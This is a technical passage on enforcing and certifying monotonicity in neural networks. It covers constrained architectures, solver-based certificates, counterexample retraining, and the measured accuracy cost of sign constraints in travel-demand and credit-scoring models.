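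Normalisation limits how steep a network can be. Than proves that layer normalisation cannot amplify a small change by more than 1/√(σ² + ε), and that many normalisation layers can reduce the upper bound on a network's steepness exponentially when the variances are large. This may make stretches where the slope has the wrong sign shallower, but the theory leaves out the trainable scales, which could make those stretches steep again. A limit on steepness also does not constrain the sign of the slope, because a function f and its mirror image −f are equally steep.

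### Replacing normalisation with an increasing function

The coupling between units disappears if the network applies a fixed function to each value separately. Dynamic Tanh, designed to replace layer normalisation, computes γ tanh(αx) + β. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant called Derf, which replaces tanh with the error function, a similar S-shaped curve, and adds a trainable shift. In an image classification test, accuracy was 82.3% with layer normalisation, 82.5% with Dynamic Tanh and 82.8% with Derf, so the substitution need not reduce accuracy.

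In the three-unit example, changing the third value no longer affects the middle one. The function is increasing as long as γ and α have the same sign, but ordinary training does not ensure this. When Chen and colleagues negated the error function to make it decreasing, accuracy barely changed, from 82.6% to 82.5%. Later weights can compensate for the change of sign. Functions that both rose and fell did worse, at 80.7% to 81.6%. Making sublayers monotone inside a language model would therefore require restricting γ and α to the same sign as well as replacing the normalisation.

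### Turning a limit on steepness into a guarantee

A limit on steepness becomes useful for signs once the network has something to add to it. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams do this in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*. They first build a network g whose slope in every input is between −λ and λ, where λ is a number that the modeller chooses. They then add λx for each input x that should have an increasing effect:

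f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the constrained inputs).

The slope of f in a constrained input is the slope of g plus λ, so it is between 0 and 2λ. This is a hard constraint, even though the weights of g can have any sign.

The example network has slopes of 1, −2 and 1, so its steepest slope is 2 in absolute value. Adding 2x gives slopes of 3, 0 and 3, which turns the dip into a flat stretch. But the steepest slope of a large network is difficult to find exactly, so the method uses an upper bound that is easy to compute from the weights. In the example, that bound is the sum of the absolute values of the weight products, 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. Adding 7x gives slopes of 8, 5 and 8, so the function is still monotone but much steeper than necessary.

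In practice, the line is added before training rather than to a finished network, and g learns the difference between the target and the line. For example, the bus curve min(x, 1) is x/2 plus a function that rises with slope 1/2 up to x = 1 and then falls with slope −1/2, so a limit of λ = 1/2 is enough. A smaller limit would make the curve's initial slope of 1 impossible.

Nolte and colleagues keep g within the limit by rescaling the weights. In a network with D layers, they add up the absolute values of the weights into each unit. If the sum exceeds the D-th root of λ, they divide those weights by the factor that brings the sum down to that root. With three layers and λ = 8, the absolute values of the weights into each unit can add up to at most 2, and the limits for the three layers multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

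To make f flat, g must have a slope of exactly −λ, which is the steepest it is allowed, and relu networks often can't reach that limit. For example, the function |x| never has a slope steeper than 1, but the obvious relu network for it, relu(x) + relu(−x), has output weights that add up to 2. Nolte and colleagues therefore use GroupSort, an activation that sorts the values in small groups instead of setting negative ones to zero. Sorting x and −x gives −|x| and |x|, and a single output weight of 1 then selects |x|.

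Limiting each slope of g separately lets the model represent a region where neither of two constrained inputs has any effect. A limit of λ on the Euclidean length of the gradient would prevent this, because a gradient with a slope of −λ in both inputs has length 1.41λ. If the two slopes of f were equal, neither could then be below 0.29λ.

Nolte and colleagues developed the method for LHCb, an experiment at CERN that must select in real time which particle collisions to keep. The physicists wanted candidates with larger displacements and momenta always to score higher, since unusual events are most likely to be interesting. In a simplified version with two inputs, an ordinary network rejected some candidates with very large displacements, and so lost particles with long lifetimes. The monotone network kept them but lost a few per cent in overall efficiency. Monotone decision trees also worked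 but had a jagged decision boundary, which can cause problems in later analysis. LHCb adopted the monotone network for its live data selection.

The networks used on public data were very small. The one in the earlier COMPAS comparison had 37 parameters and was half a percentage point more accurate than a certified network from Liu and colleagues with 23,112. On chest X-rays combined with four items of patient data, with the image network trained as well, accuracy was 70.0%, against 66.3% for the certified network. Only two of the four items had a sign constraint, so much of that gain may come from how the architecture handles the other inputs.

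Larger networks can have bounded slopes too. With three layers of 1,024 units, they fitted every training label in CIFAR-100, even when the labels were random. A slope limit therefore need not make a network too rigid, but it also doesn't prevent overfitting, at least when λ is large. Nolte and colleagues list some open problems, including poor starting weights for large λ. With a different way of rescaling the weights, GroupSort networks are proven to be able to approximate any function within the slope limit. There is no such proof yet for Nolte and colleagues' method, though they have found no function that it fails to fit.

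### When structure alone is enough

Writing down the slope is a practical way to see what could change its sign. Nothing can change it in the network with the added line or in a TasteNet that ends in minus an exponential. In L-MNL, with cost confined to the linear part, the sign depends on one trained coefficient, which may be wrong but is quick to check.

An unconstrained TasteNet takes more work to check, but the check can still be complete. In the London data, the personal characteristics are age from 5 to 99, a binary gender variable, zero to two vehicles, and a household size from one to nine. With age in whole years, that makes 95 × 2 × 3 × 9 = 5,130 possible combinations. Evaluating the cost coefficient for each combination would determine its sign for everyone in that range at any fare, without a penalty or a proof. An additive model is similarly easy to check, because each input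 has a single curve.

ASU-DNN doesn't allow this, because each of the 5,130 travellers has a whole surface of times and costs, and checking any finite number of points on it leaves gaps. Separate utilities still reduce the number of slopes to examine, and that may be enough for a planner who mainly wants forecasts and can see that the important elasticities are sensible. Where a rule must hold exactly, as in credit scoring, the modeller needs either a structure with the sign built in or a proof that the trained network obeys the rule.

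## Proving that a trained network is monotone

When monotonicity must hold exactly, a modeller can build it into the network's formula or check it after training. To check it, the modeller trains an ordinary ReLU network, with or without a penalty, and then has a computer search a stated input region for a slope with the wrong sign. If the search is exhaustive and finds none, it proves that this network is monotone over that region. Such a proof is called a certificate. If the search finds a wrong slope, the modeller can retrain the network or correct its predictions one by one.

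### Checking every activation pattern

A relu network's slopes change only when a hidden unit switches on or off, so there are finitely many slopes and an exhaustive search is possible. Over a box of inputs, the network is therefore monotone in an input exactly when its slope with respect to that input is at least zero for every on-off pattern that occurs in the box.

The example network, f(x) = relu(x) − 3 relu(x − 1) + 3 relu(x − 1.5), has three hidden units and so eight conceivable activation patterns, but only three occur between x = 0 and x = 3. Their slopes are 1, −2 and 1. The smallest, −2, occurs on the interval from 1 to 1.5, so the modeller learns both that the network is not monotone and where it decreases.

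The check has to leave out patterns that no input produces. Swapping the signs of the last two terms gives

h(x) = relu(x) + 3 relu(x − 1) − 3 relu(x − 1.5),

which has slopes of 1, 4 and 1. It is monotone, although non-negative weights would rule out its −3. A slope of 1 − 3 = −2 would require the third unit to be on and the second off, but x can't be above 1.5 and below 1 at the same time.

Listing the patterns soon becomes impractical. A single hidden layer of 100 units on the 13 inputs of the COMPAS data can have about eight quadrillion of them.

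### Finding the smallest slope with a solver

Liu and colleagues avoid the list by turning the question into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each hidden unit gets a switch zᵢ that is 0 or 1. Let pᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ be the value that reaches the unit, and let lᵢ and uᵢ be its lowest and highest possible values over the input box. Two constraints link the switch to the input:

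pᵢ ≤ uᵢzᵢ and pᵢ ≥ lᵢ(1 − zᵢ).

A positive pᵢ forces the switch zᵢ to 1, and a negative one forces it to 0. For a network with one hidden layer, the slope in input ℓ is the sum of aᵢwᵢ,ℓzᵢ, which is linear in the switches. The solver minimizes this sum over the input values and the switches. If the minimum is at least zero for every constrained input, the network is certified as monotone.

The solver first allows fractional switches, which makes the problem easy but can underestimate the minimum slope. For h on [0, 3], the first unit is always on, so its switch is 1. The relaxed minimum is at x = 1.5, where the constraints allow the second switch to be 0.25 and the third to be 1. This gives a lower bound on the slope of 1 + 0.75 − 3 = −1.25, which is negative and so doesn't settle whether h is monotone. The solver then considers the third unit off and on separately. When it is off, the slope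 is at least 1. When it is on, x is at least 1.5, so the second unit is also on and the slope is exactly 1. The slope is positive in both cases, so h is monotone.

A solver can stop as soon as its lower bound reaches zero, even if it hasn't found the exact minimum. Liu and colleagues still consider an exact solution impractical with around 1,000 switches. Two inputs are enough to confirm a violation, but Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that proving none exists is co-NP-complete for relu networks, as earlier work on rules extracted from networks had also found. A method whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the network therefore exists only if P = NP, so a better encoding is unlikely to remove the difficulty.

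Wurm's proof converts a logical formula into a network q(z) that is positive somewhere if the formula has a solution and zero everywhere otherwise. The larger network relu(q(z) − t), with t between 0 and 1, falls as t rises only where q(z) is positive. Checking whether the larger network ever falls as t rises therefore determines whether the formula has a solution. The proof concerns the worst case, and many trained networks may be much easier to check.

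Sigmoid networks are at least as hard to verify, because their slopes vary continuously and there is no finite list of activation patterns to check. Liu and colleagues suggest enclosing the activation's slope between two step functions and minimising the resulting lower bound on the network's derivative. A nonnegative minimum still proves that the network is monotone, but a negative one may only mean that the steps were too coarse.

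### Raising the penalty until the check passes

An ordinary network will usually fail the check, so Liu and colleagues combine it with a penalty on wrong slopes:

1. They train the network with a penalty weight of 1, using 1,024 random points that change at every training step.
2. They compute the smallest slope, or a lower bound on it.
3. If the result is negative, they multiply the weight by 10 and train again.

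They found that a squared penalty without a margin always left the smallest slope slightly below zero, as expected at any finite weight, so they added a small margin. Their printed formula squares the larger of the margin and the negated slope, which would ignore small violations instead of preventing them. The loop is not guaranteed to end with a useful model, because a constant network also passes.

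In deeper networks, the slopes contain products of switches from different layers, so the problem is no longer linear. Making it linear again requires a new variable for every path through the network. Three hidden layers of 20 units have 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 paths, and Liu and colleagues expect that current solvers could not finish within an hour on a network of that size.

One method cuts the network into blocks of two layers and certifies each block separately. A composition of increasing functions is increasing, so if every block is certified, the whole network is monotone. Each block after the first is checked over the range of values that the previous block can produce. To let the network respond freely to unconstrained inputs, the method connects half the units at the end of each block only to values that don't depend on the constrained inputs, and allows those units to increase or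 decrease with these values.

This test is stricter than necessary, because two decreasing blocks in a row make an increasing network but would both fail. Liu and colleagues therefore penalise wrong slopes in every block during training, which favours networks that the test can prove monotone. Blocks of a single layer would be even easier to check, but every weight on a constrained path would then need the right sign.

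Wide layers of 40, 100 or 200 units alternate with narrow layers of 20. The networks chosen for the four data sets have between 8,492 and 23,112 parameters, not counting the image network used with the chest X-rays. Checking a two-layer network with 100 units in the first layer took less than four seconds on a 48-core machine.

Sign restrictions would exclude some networks that can be certified as monotone. In four certified networks, Liu and colleagues multiplied the weights along each path from a constrained input to the output. The product was negative on 28% to 43% of the paths, so checking the signs of the weights alone could not have proved any of the four monotone.

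### Faster bounds for larger networks

A faster check bounds the slopes layer by layer. A unit that is on for some inputs and off for others contributes between zero and its full term. For h on [0, 3], this puts the slope between 1 + 0 − 3 = −2 and 1 + 3 + 0 = 4. The lower bound is too low to prove that h is monotone, but splitting the interval at 1.5 and repeating the calculation on each half proves it.

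*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) makes such bounds tighter by using sloping lines instead of constants, and also applies the method to monotonicity. Its main experiments bound the sum of the absolute slopes over all inputs. For a network with 32 units per layer, an exact mixed-integer method found 12.13 in 16 seconds, and the new method gave 12.28 in seven. With 64 units per layer, the exact method timed out after 1,000 seconds with an upper bound of 103, while the new method gave 17.5 in about six seconds. Proving monotonicity involves the same trade-off between speed and tightness, and a looser bound is sufficient if it stays above zero.

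### Retraining on counterexamples

In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) look for two inputs that differ only in one constrained feature, where the input with the higher value has the lower output. For f, the worst such pair is x = 1 and x = 1.5, with outputs of 1 and 0. Their solver decides whether a set of logical and linear conditions has a solution. Because the conditions compare two outputs instead of checking slopes, they contain no products of switches, and a deep network needs only a few of them per unit.

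The networks were small, with three layers of 12 or 16 units, but none was monotone after ordinary training. Depending on the data set and feature, about 1% to 99% of test points belonged to a pair that violated monotonicity. The highest figure came from heart disease data, where predicted risk should rise with both blood pressure and cholesterol. Finding the worst pair for one feature in a fuel-economy model for cars took 48 minutes.

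For retraining, Sivaraman and colleagues therefore use an easier search that keeps each training point fixed and looks for the worst violation involving it, first among lower values of the constrained features and then among higher ones. They add the counterexamples to the training data for the next round. In classification, each counterexample takes the label of the original training point. In regression, the training point and its counterexamples all get the average of the network's predictions for them, which can replace an observed value with an artificial one. For f at x = 2, the worst violation is at x = 1. The network predicts 0.5 and 1 at these points, so both get a target of 0.75, although the observed value at x = 2 is 0.5.

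Retraining, like a penalty, does not guarantee that the network is monotone. On average, it removed 62% of the counterexamples on test data. It removed all of them for working hours in a model of income, but only a third for blood pressure and cholesterol together.

### Correcting each prediction

A correction at prediction time guarantees monotonicity without changing the network. The upper envelope replaces f(x) with the highest output at any input that is no higher than x in the constrained features and equal to x in the others. Raising a constrained feature only adds inputs to this search, so the highest output can't fall. The lower envelope uses the lowest output at any input that is no lower than x in the constrained features and equal to x in the others. Raising a constrained feature only removes inputs from this search, so the lowest output can't fall either.

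In the example, the highest value of f between 0 and 2 is f(1) = 1, so the upper envelope is 1 at x = 2, where f is 0.5. The envelope stays at 1 until x = 2.5, where f reaches 1 again. The lower envelope is 0 up to x = 1.5 and equals f after that.

The original network fits all three training points exactly, but the upper envelope misses the target at x = 2 by 0.5, and the lower envelope misses the target at x = 0.5 by the same amount. The earlier monotone function g fits all three points. Taking an envelope corrects the order of the predictions but does not find the monotone function that fits the data best, and a bump in a region without data can change predictions where there are data. Sivaraman and colleagues choose whichever envelope fits the training data better.

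With several constrained features, the search has to vary them together. Suppose f has a high value at (3, 3). A search that lowers only one feature at a time can find this value from (3, 5) by lowering the second feature, but not from (7, 5), where both features have to change. The corrected prediction at (7, 5) could then be lower than the one at (3, 5), even though neither feature is lower at (7, 5).

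Each corrected prediction for the car data took a few seconds. This time grew much more with the size of the network than with the number of constrained features. At three seconds each, 10,000 predictions would take more than eight hours. Such delays may be acceptable for overnight credit decisions but not for setting fares while customers wait. Sivaraman and colleagues argue that even a significant slowdown is justified where violating monotonicity would be unsafe, unethical or illegal.

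### Checking two corners of a box

A network that is monotone by construction needs no separate proof of monotonicity, and its other properties are easier to prove. If a function increases in every input, its lowest value over a box is at the corner where every input is lowest, and its highest is at the opposite corner. For example, a bank might want to show that predicted risk stays below 5% for everyone with at most two missed payments and at most 30% of their credit limit in use. If these are the only inputs, the bank only has to evaluate the network once, at both upper limits. If the network also has unconstrained inputs, the bank still has to search over those.

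*Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) uses the same fact to find which inputs are sufficient for a prediction. In its example, a student gets 10 for a quiz, 10 for an exam, 5 for homework and 0 for an optional project, and the final grade is A. The method tests one mark at a time by setting it to its lowest and highest values. If the grade is the same both times, the method lets that mark vary in later tests. Otherwise it keeps the mark fixed. Lowering the quiz mark to 0 reduces the grade to C, and lowering the exam mark to 0 reduces it to E, so both stay fixed. Changing the other two marks doesn't affect the grade. Eight evaluations are enough to prove that the student's quiz and exam marks alone guarantee an A. The method works for any classifier that is monotone in every input.

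*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, from October 2026, extends corner checking to functions that both rise and fall. Its network is the difference of two monotone subnetworks, Φ₊ − Φ₋. Over a box with lowest corner a and highest corner b, the output always lies between

Φ₊(a) − Φ₋(b) and Φ₊(b) − Φ₋(a).

The width of these bounds depends on the split. The obvious split of f puts its positive terms in Φ₊ and its negative term in Φ₋. On [0, 3], Φ₊ then rises from 0 to 7.5 and Φ₋ from 0 to 6, so the bounds are −6 and 7.5, while f stays between 0 and 1.5. A better split puts all the rises of f, a total of 2.5, in Φ₊ and the fall of 1 in Φ₋. The bounds are then −1 and 2.5. Their width, 3.5, equals the total distance that f moves up and down, and the paper proves that no split gives narrower bounds.

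Adding the width to the training loss can reduce it. On a simulated dynamical system called Tanks, a small weight on this term cut the width from 1.88 times the range of sampled outputs to 1.00 times, while barely worsening the fit. A weight 100 times larger reduced R², the share of variance explained, from 0.9998 to 0.86.

The next table compares methods for bounding the output of eight-layer networks with one input. CROWN computes linear bounds through the layers, and α-CROWN also optimises them.

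| Method | Width relative to sampled output range | Time per input interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two corners | 1.05 | 0.21 ms |
| Interval bounds, layer by layer | 1.05 | 2.35 ms |
| CROWN | 1.26 | 53.8 ms |
| α-CROWN | 1.002 | 4,330 ms |

Ordinary interval bounds have the same width for this architecture, so the two-corner calculation is faster but no tighter. The advantage also depends on depth. With only two layers, the two-corner bounds were 5.9 times the sampled range, compared with 1.08 for zonotopes, which track how errors in different units are related. The experiments cover only regression, and the bounds apply to the network's output, which may differ from the real system's behaviour.

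### Certifying the safety of a monotone system

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, from November 2026, applies corner checking to systems that change over time, such as motorway traffic. The method looks for a barrier certificate, a function B of the system's state that is below a threshold δ at every starting state and above δ at every unsafe one. If no step of the system can take B from below δ to above it, the system never becomes unsafe.

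The method assumes that the system is monotone, so that a higher state now leads to a higher state at the next step. It also assumes that every state above an unsafe state is unsafe, as when danger means too many cars on a road. The paper proves that if such a system is safe, a monotone barrier certificate exists. The method divides the possible states into boxes and, in the simplest version, makes three checks:

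- In each box that contains starting states, B is low enough at the highest corner.
- In each box that contains unsafe states, B is high enough at the lowest corner.
- In every box where B is at most δ at the lowest corner, B is still at most δ one step after the highest corner.

The third check covers every state x in the box. If B(x) is at most δ, so is B at the lowest corner, and the check then ensures that B is at most δ at the state after the highest corner. The state after x is no higher than that one, so B is at most δ there too. Checking a finite set of points is therefore a proof here, unlike finding no violations on the grids used to test soft constraints. Training continues until the total violation is exactly zero.

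In a simulation of oscillators linked like a large power grid, with 13,659 state variables, the method found a certificate in 787 seconds using 13,666 simulator queries. A traffic model with 1,000 variables took 542 seconds and 151,001 queries. On a population model with two variables, the method took five seconds, while two earlier methods succeeded in 48 and 86 seconds. With three variables, neither earlier method finished within 12 hours.

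The query counts are small because the number of boxes did not grow with the number of variables. Some models also needed checks over many steps instead of one, up to 50,000 steps for traffic. In a two-variable traffic example with single-step checks, four boxes were not enough, and the method ended up using 103,000. The method also relies on the user to know that the system is monotone. If that assumption is wrong, passing all the checks does not prove that the system is safe.

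### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate of monotonicity applies only to the region that was checked. The example network f is not monotone on [0, 3], but it would pass a check on [0, 1] or on [1.5, 3], since its smallest slope on each of those intervals is 1. If the region is taken from the range of the training data, the certificate does not cover a borrower with more missed payments than anyone in that data.

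Retraining also invalidates the certificate. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) contrasts checks after training, which certify one setting of the parameters at a time, with structures that guarantee the sign at every training step. If an update lowers the second output weight of h from 3 to 1.9, the slopes become 1, 2.9 and −0.1, so the function falls from x = 1.5 onwards. A lender who updates a model every month has to repeat the check every month. Rounding the weights to save memory also requires a new check.

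Finally, the solver takes the required sign as given. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that their method can also enforce monotonicity in features that should not have it. A proof that a network's predicted rice demand falls as the price rises could be correct, yet the network would still be wrong about the poor households in Hunan. In the heart disease example, where 99% of test points violate the expected directions, the network may have overfitted, or risk may not rise with blood pressure and cholesterol once the other measurements are fixed. A certificate can't show which explanation is right.

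## What the constraints cost or gain in accuracy

A lender bound by a rule must enforce the sign regardless of its effect on accuracy, but a planner who mainly wants good forecasts can choose, and needs to know whether the constraint improves or worsens them. In theory, this depends mostly on whether the true relationship has the required sign and on how much data there is.

### Why a true sign should help

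Suppose many analysts each draw a sample of the same size from the same population and train the same kind of network. Their predictions f̂(x) at a given input x will differ. The average squared distance between these predictions and the true value f*(x) is

(average of f̂(x) − f*(x))² + variance of f̂(x).

The first term, the squared bias, measures how far the average prediction is from the truth, and the variance measures how much the predictions vary from sample to sample.

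A sign constraint shrinks the set of functions that training can choose from. If the true response has the required sign, the constraint removes only wrong functions. Predictions vary less from one training sample to another because fewer functions can fit the chance patterns in any one sample.

For example, suppose the true outputs at a low and a high input are 1 and 2, and a network gives 3 and 1. The nearest pair that doesn't decrease is 2 and 2, and using it instead cuts the total squared error from 5 to 1. Such a correction always lowers the error if the assumed sign is correct. Any weighted average of two functions that are monotone in the same direction is also monotone in that direction, so these functions form a convex set. Moving an estimate to the nearest point of a convex set that contains the truth lowers its squared error by at least the square of the distance moved. Constrained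 training usually gives a different function from this correction, so for a network the result is a guide but doesn't guarantee a lower error.

A single slope is enough to show the effect of sample size. Let y = sx + noise, scaled so that the usual estimate of s from n observations is normally distributed around s with a standard error of 1/√n. The constrained estimate is the same, but with negative values set to zero. The table gives its mean squared error as a multiple of the unconstrained estimate's.

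| Observations | True slope 0.1 (constraint true) | True slope −0.1 (constraint false) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 1.24 |
| 400 | 0.96 | 4.04 |
| 900 | 1.00 | 9.00 |

With 25 observations and a true slope of 0.1, the unconstrained estimate has the wrong sign in 31% of samples, so the constraint often corrects it. With 900 observations, the sign is wrong in about 0.14% of samples, so the constraint makes almost no difference.

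A false constraint adds a bias that more data cannot remove. As the sample grows, the unconstrained estimate approaches the true value of −0.1 while the constrained one approaches 0, so the constrained estimate's squared error never falls below 0.01. The false constraint still helps when there are fewer than about 70 observations, because 0 is closer to −0.1 than a typical unconstrained estimate is. An improvement in predictions from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the constraint has the right sign.

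Even a true constraint can add a little bias. If the true slope is exactly zero, replacing negative estimates with zero raises the average estimate from zero to 0.4 standard errors. The mean squared error still halves, and the bias disappears as the sample grows.

A true constraint should help most when the sample is small and the unconstrained model often has the wrong sign. This assumes that training finds the best function available, which hard constraints can prevent. For example, Sartor and colleagues measured exploding gradients in networks with non-negative weights. A hard constraint can therefore reduce accuracy even when its sign is true.

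### Two travel surveys and six penalties

Feng and colleagues tested gradient penalties on samples of different sizes from two travel surveys. The Chicago survey, from 2018 and 2019, has 26,099 trips, 70% of them by car. The London survey has 81,086 trips and a larger share of public transport. Cycling was rare in both cities, so they merged it with walking. From each survey they made three data sets:

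- 10,000 random trips, with 7,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing the penalty weight and 2,000 for testing.
- 1,000 random trips, with 800 for training and 200 for choosing the weight, plus another 500 for testing.
- 10,000 trips sorted by cost, with the cheapest 80% for training and choosing the weight and the most expensive 20% for testing. The cost was that of driving in Chicago and the public transport fare in London.

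Strong regularity is the share of trips for which a slightly higher cost lowers the option's probability by more than a tiny amount. Weak regularity also counts trips for which the probability stays flat. Even a logit with a negative cost coefficient can fall just short of 100% on the strong measure, because its slope is almost zero when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

Feng and colleagues formed the six penalties by applying each of two designs to the slopes of the choice probabilities, the utilities and the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood involves only the option that the traveller chose. The sum design adds up only the wrong-signed slopes, which makes it the plain penalty with no margin. The norm design squares all the slopes, whatever their sign, and adds them.

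Feng and colleagues trained ten networks for each setting, each with four hidden layers of 100 units. The next table shows the change in log-likelihood per 1,000 test trips, compared with the same type of model without a constraint. Log-likelihood is higher when a model gives more probability to the choices people made. The last column is for TasteNet, which has a linear utility and uses an exponential to force the sign.

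| Data | Strong regularity without penalty | Sum penalty on probabilities | Sum penalty on utilities | Sum penalty on log-likelihood | TasteNet with exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 10,000 trips | 0.888 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +2.3 | −0.7 |
| London, 10,000 trips | 0.950 | +1.7 | +1.7 | −6.5 | −3.6 |
| Chicago, 1,000 trips | 0.664 | +14.4 | +1.8 | +10.8 | +22.6 |
| London, 1,000 trips | 0.904 | −12.4 | +9.6 | −25.2 | +19.2 |
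| Chicago, sorted | 0.317 | +56.3 | +94.1 | +61.9 | −254.6 |
| London, sorted | 0.185 | +13.8 | +14.8 | +12.9 | +35.5 |

In Chicago, the penalty on probabilities raised strong regularity from 0.888 to 0.990 with 10,000 trips and from 0.664 to 0.985 with 1,000. The log-likelihood improved from −1351.9 to −1344.3 in the large sample and from −375.1 to −367.9 in the small one. Per trip, the gain was almost four times as large in the small sample, as the theory implies. Accuracy barely changed, from 72.9% to 73.0% in the large sample and from 70.5% to 70.3% in the small one.

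The effect of sample size is even clearer in TasteNet, where the exponential constraint improved the likelihood in both cities with 1,000 trips but slightly reduced it in both with 10,000.

The main exception among the penalty results is the small London sample, where all three penalties raised strong regularity to at least 0.99 but only the penalty on utilities improved the test likelihood. All three had produced higher log-likelihoods than no penalty on the 200 trips used to choose the weight (−138.9 to −140.5, against −143.3), but 200 trips are too few to choose it reliably. The unpenalised London network was also already fairly regular, at 0.904, so a penalty had less to correct.

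The effect of a higher penalty weight depended on sample size. With 10,000 trips, the likelihood only declined as the weight rose, slowly up to about 0.1 for the penalty on probabilities and sharply above 10. With 1,000 Chicago trips, raising the weight from 0.0001 to 0.1 improved the log-likelihood by 1.9% and strong regularity by 29.4 percentage points. But in that smaller sample, raising the weight of the penalty on utilities from 0.1 to 100 worsened the log-likelihood by 4.8% and added only two points of regularity.

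Feng and colleagues suggest that if good predictions require a large penalty weight, travellers may not behave as assumed. The bias-variance argument implies the opposite. If a stronger penalty improves predictions for new trips from the same population, either the assumed sign is right or the sample is too small for a wrong sign to matter.

### Penalising size instead of direction

On the 10,000 Chicago trips, even with the best penalty weights Feng and colleagues found, the norm penalties made the log-likelihood slightly worse, at −1353.9 to −1362.0, and reduced strong regularity from 0.888 to between 0.706 and 0.857. Much larger penalty weights flattened the demand curves, so weak regularity approached 100% while strong regularity approached zero.

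A norm penalty, which penalizes the size of the slopes, shrinks correct slopes along with wrong ones. Its failure suggests that the sum penalties helped by doing more than smoothing the network. However, Feng and colleagues did not report results for norm penalties on the 1,000-trip samples, where general smoothing is most likely to help because data are scarce.

### When the sign does not explain the result

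If a constraint works by reducing variance, the model should fit its training data less well and new data better. This happened in the small Chicago sample, where the penalty on probabilities lowered the training log-likelihood from −494.8 to −511.0 and raised the test log-likelihood.

In the large Chicago sample, the penalised networks did slightly better on the test data, but they also fitted the training data better, with a log-likelihood of −4216.5 against −4272.7. A penalty cannot improve the best fit a network can reach on its training data, so the unpenalised networks must have stopped short of their best fit. Training ended when the validation loss stopped improving, which may have happened later with the penalty. Some or all of the small test gain could therefore come from better training rather than from a better assumption about travellers.

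The worst result for a constraint in the table, on the sorted Chicago data, has a similar problem. The free TasteNet had a test log-likelihood of −1485.9. Penalties lowered it to between −1873.7 and −2003.9, the exponential constraint to −1995.0, and a ReLU constraint to −2315.4. But the free TasteNet already had a strong regularity of 1.000, so there was no wrong sign to remove. It was also the weakest version by every measure available before testing, with a much worse fit to the training data (−4847.9, compared with −4572.7 for the exponential version) and worse results on the validation trips. Yet it gave the best predictions for expensive trips, possibly because its coefficients were smaller, which would make a linear utility less extreme at high costs. The gap is weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost by enforcing a true sign.

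A hard constraint can interfere with training, as it does in ReLU-constrained TasteNets. These compute each of a traveller's coefficients as −relu(−b), where b is the output of the coefficient network. If b is negative, the coefficient equals b. If b is positive, the coefficient and its derivative with respect to b are both zero. That traveller's choices then provide no gradient to make the coefficient negative again, and b can change only through weights shared with other travellers.

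On the 10,000 Chicago trips, these networks had a weak regularity of 1.000, but their strong regularity averaged only 0.426, with a standard deviation of 0.320 over the ten networks. On average, predicted demand did not respond to cost for more than half of the trips. The unconstrained TasteNet learned the expected sign on 99.8% of the same trips and had a better log-likelihood, −1438.3 against −1463.0. The exponential version, which enforces the same sign without a flat region, reached −1439.7 with a strong regularity of 0.999, so the loss in fit came from the choice of formula.

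Feng and colleagues also point out that ordinary networks with soft constraints have a higher log-likelihood than TasteNets with hard ones, but almost all of the difference comes from TasteNet's linear utility. On the same Chicago trips, the best penalised network's log-likelihood is 95 higher than the exponential TasteNet's, while removing the constraint from TasteNet improves its log-likelihood by only 1.4. The comparison is therefore not evidence that soft constraints predict better than hard ones, or that some travellers prefer higher costs.

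### The price of monotonicity in credit scoring

The most systematic measurement of lost accuracy comes from boosted trees, not neural networks. Gradient boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier trees. A constrained version rejects splits that would move the output the wrong way. The argument about bias and variance also applies to these models, but the size of the effects may be different in networks.

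In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) trained models with and without constraints on five public credit data sets, using three software libraries. Both versions used the same data split and grid of settings, which had 625 combinations for most data sets. The price of monotonicity is the percentage by which a performance measure gets worse under the constraints.

One such measure is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Another is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. The performance losses in the next table are averages over the three libraries, except in the last column, which covers only XGBoost models with every constraint reversed.

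| Data set | Training cases | Constrained features | AUC price | Brier price | AUC price with reversed signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | about 3.7% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |

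For individual libraries, the effect of the constraints on AUC ranged from a slight gain to a 2.9% loss. These percentages understate the loss because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If an AUC of 0.90 falls by 2.9%, to 0.874, the model loses 6.5% of its advantage over guessing.

The constraints barely reduced accuracy on the two largest data sets. This suggests that the signs chosen for them were close to the truth, since a false constraint should do the most relative damage when data are plentiful. The expected improvement in accuracy on small samples did not clearly appear. On German Credit, the CatBoost library did 0.5% better with constraints and XGBoost did 1.1% worse, but with only 300 test cases neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

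The constraints reduced accuracy by far the most on the Polish bankruptcy data. Koklev suggests that 41 constraints may be too many for the amount of data. But even a large number of true constraints should help in a sample of this size, so a likelier explanation is that some of the 41 signs are false. The inputs are financial ratios, many of which move together. A ratio that is lower on average among bankrupt firms can still raise the risk of bankruptcy when the other 63 are held fixed, much as a family room lowers a house's price in Kennedy's example once the model includes floor area.

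The way the software enforces constraints may reduce accuracy further. XGBoost and LightGBM restrict the splits and output values of individual trees, which is stricter than necessary because trees that are not monotone can still add up to a monotone model.

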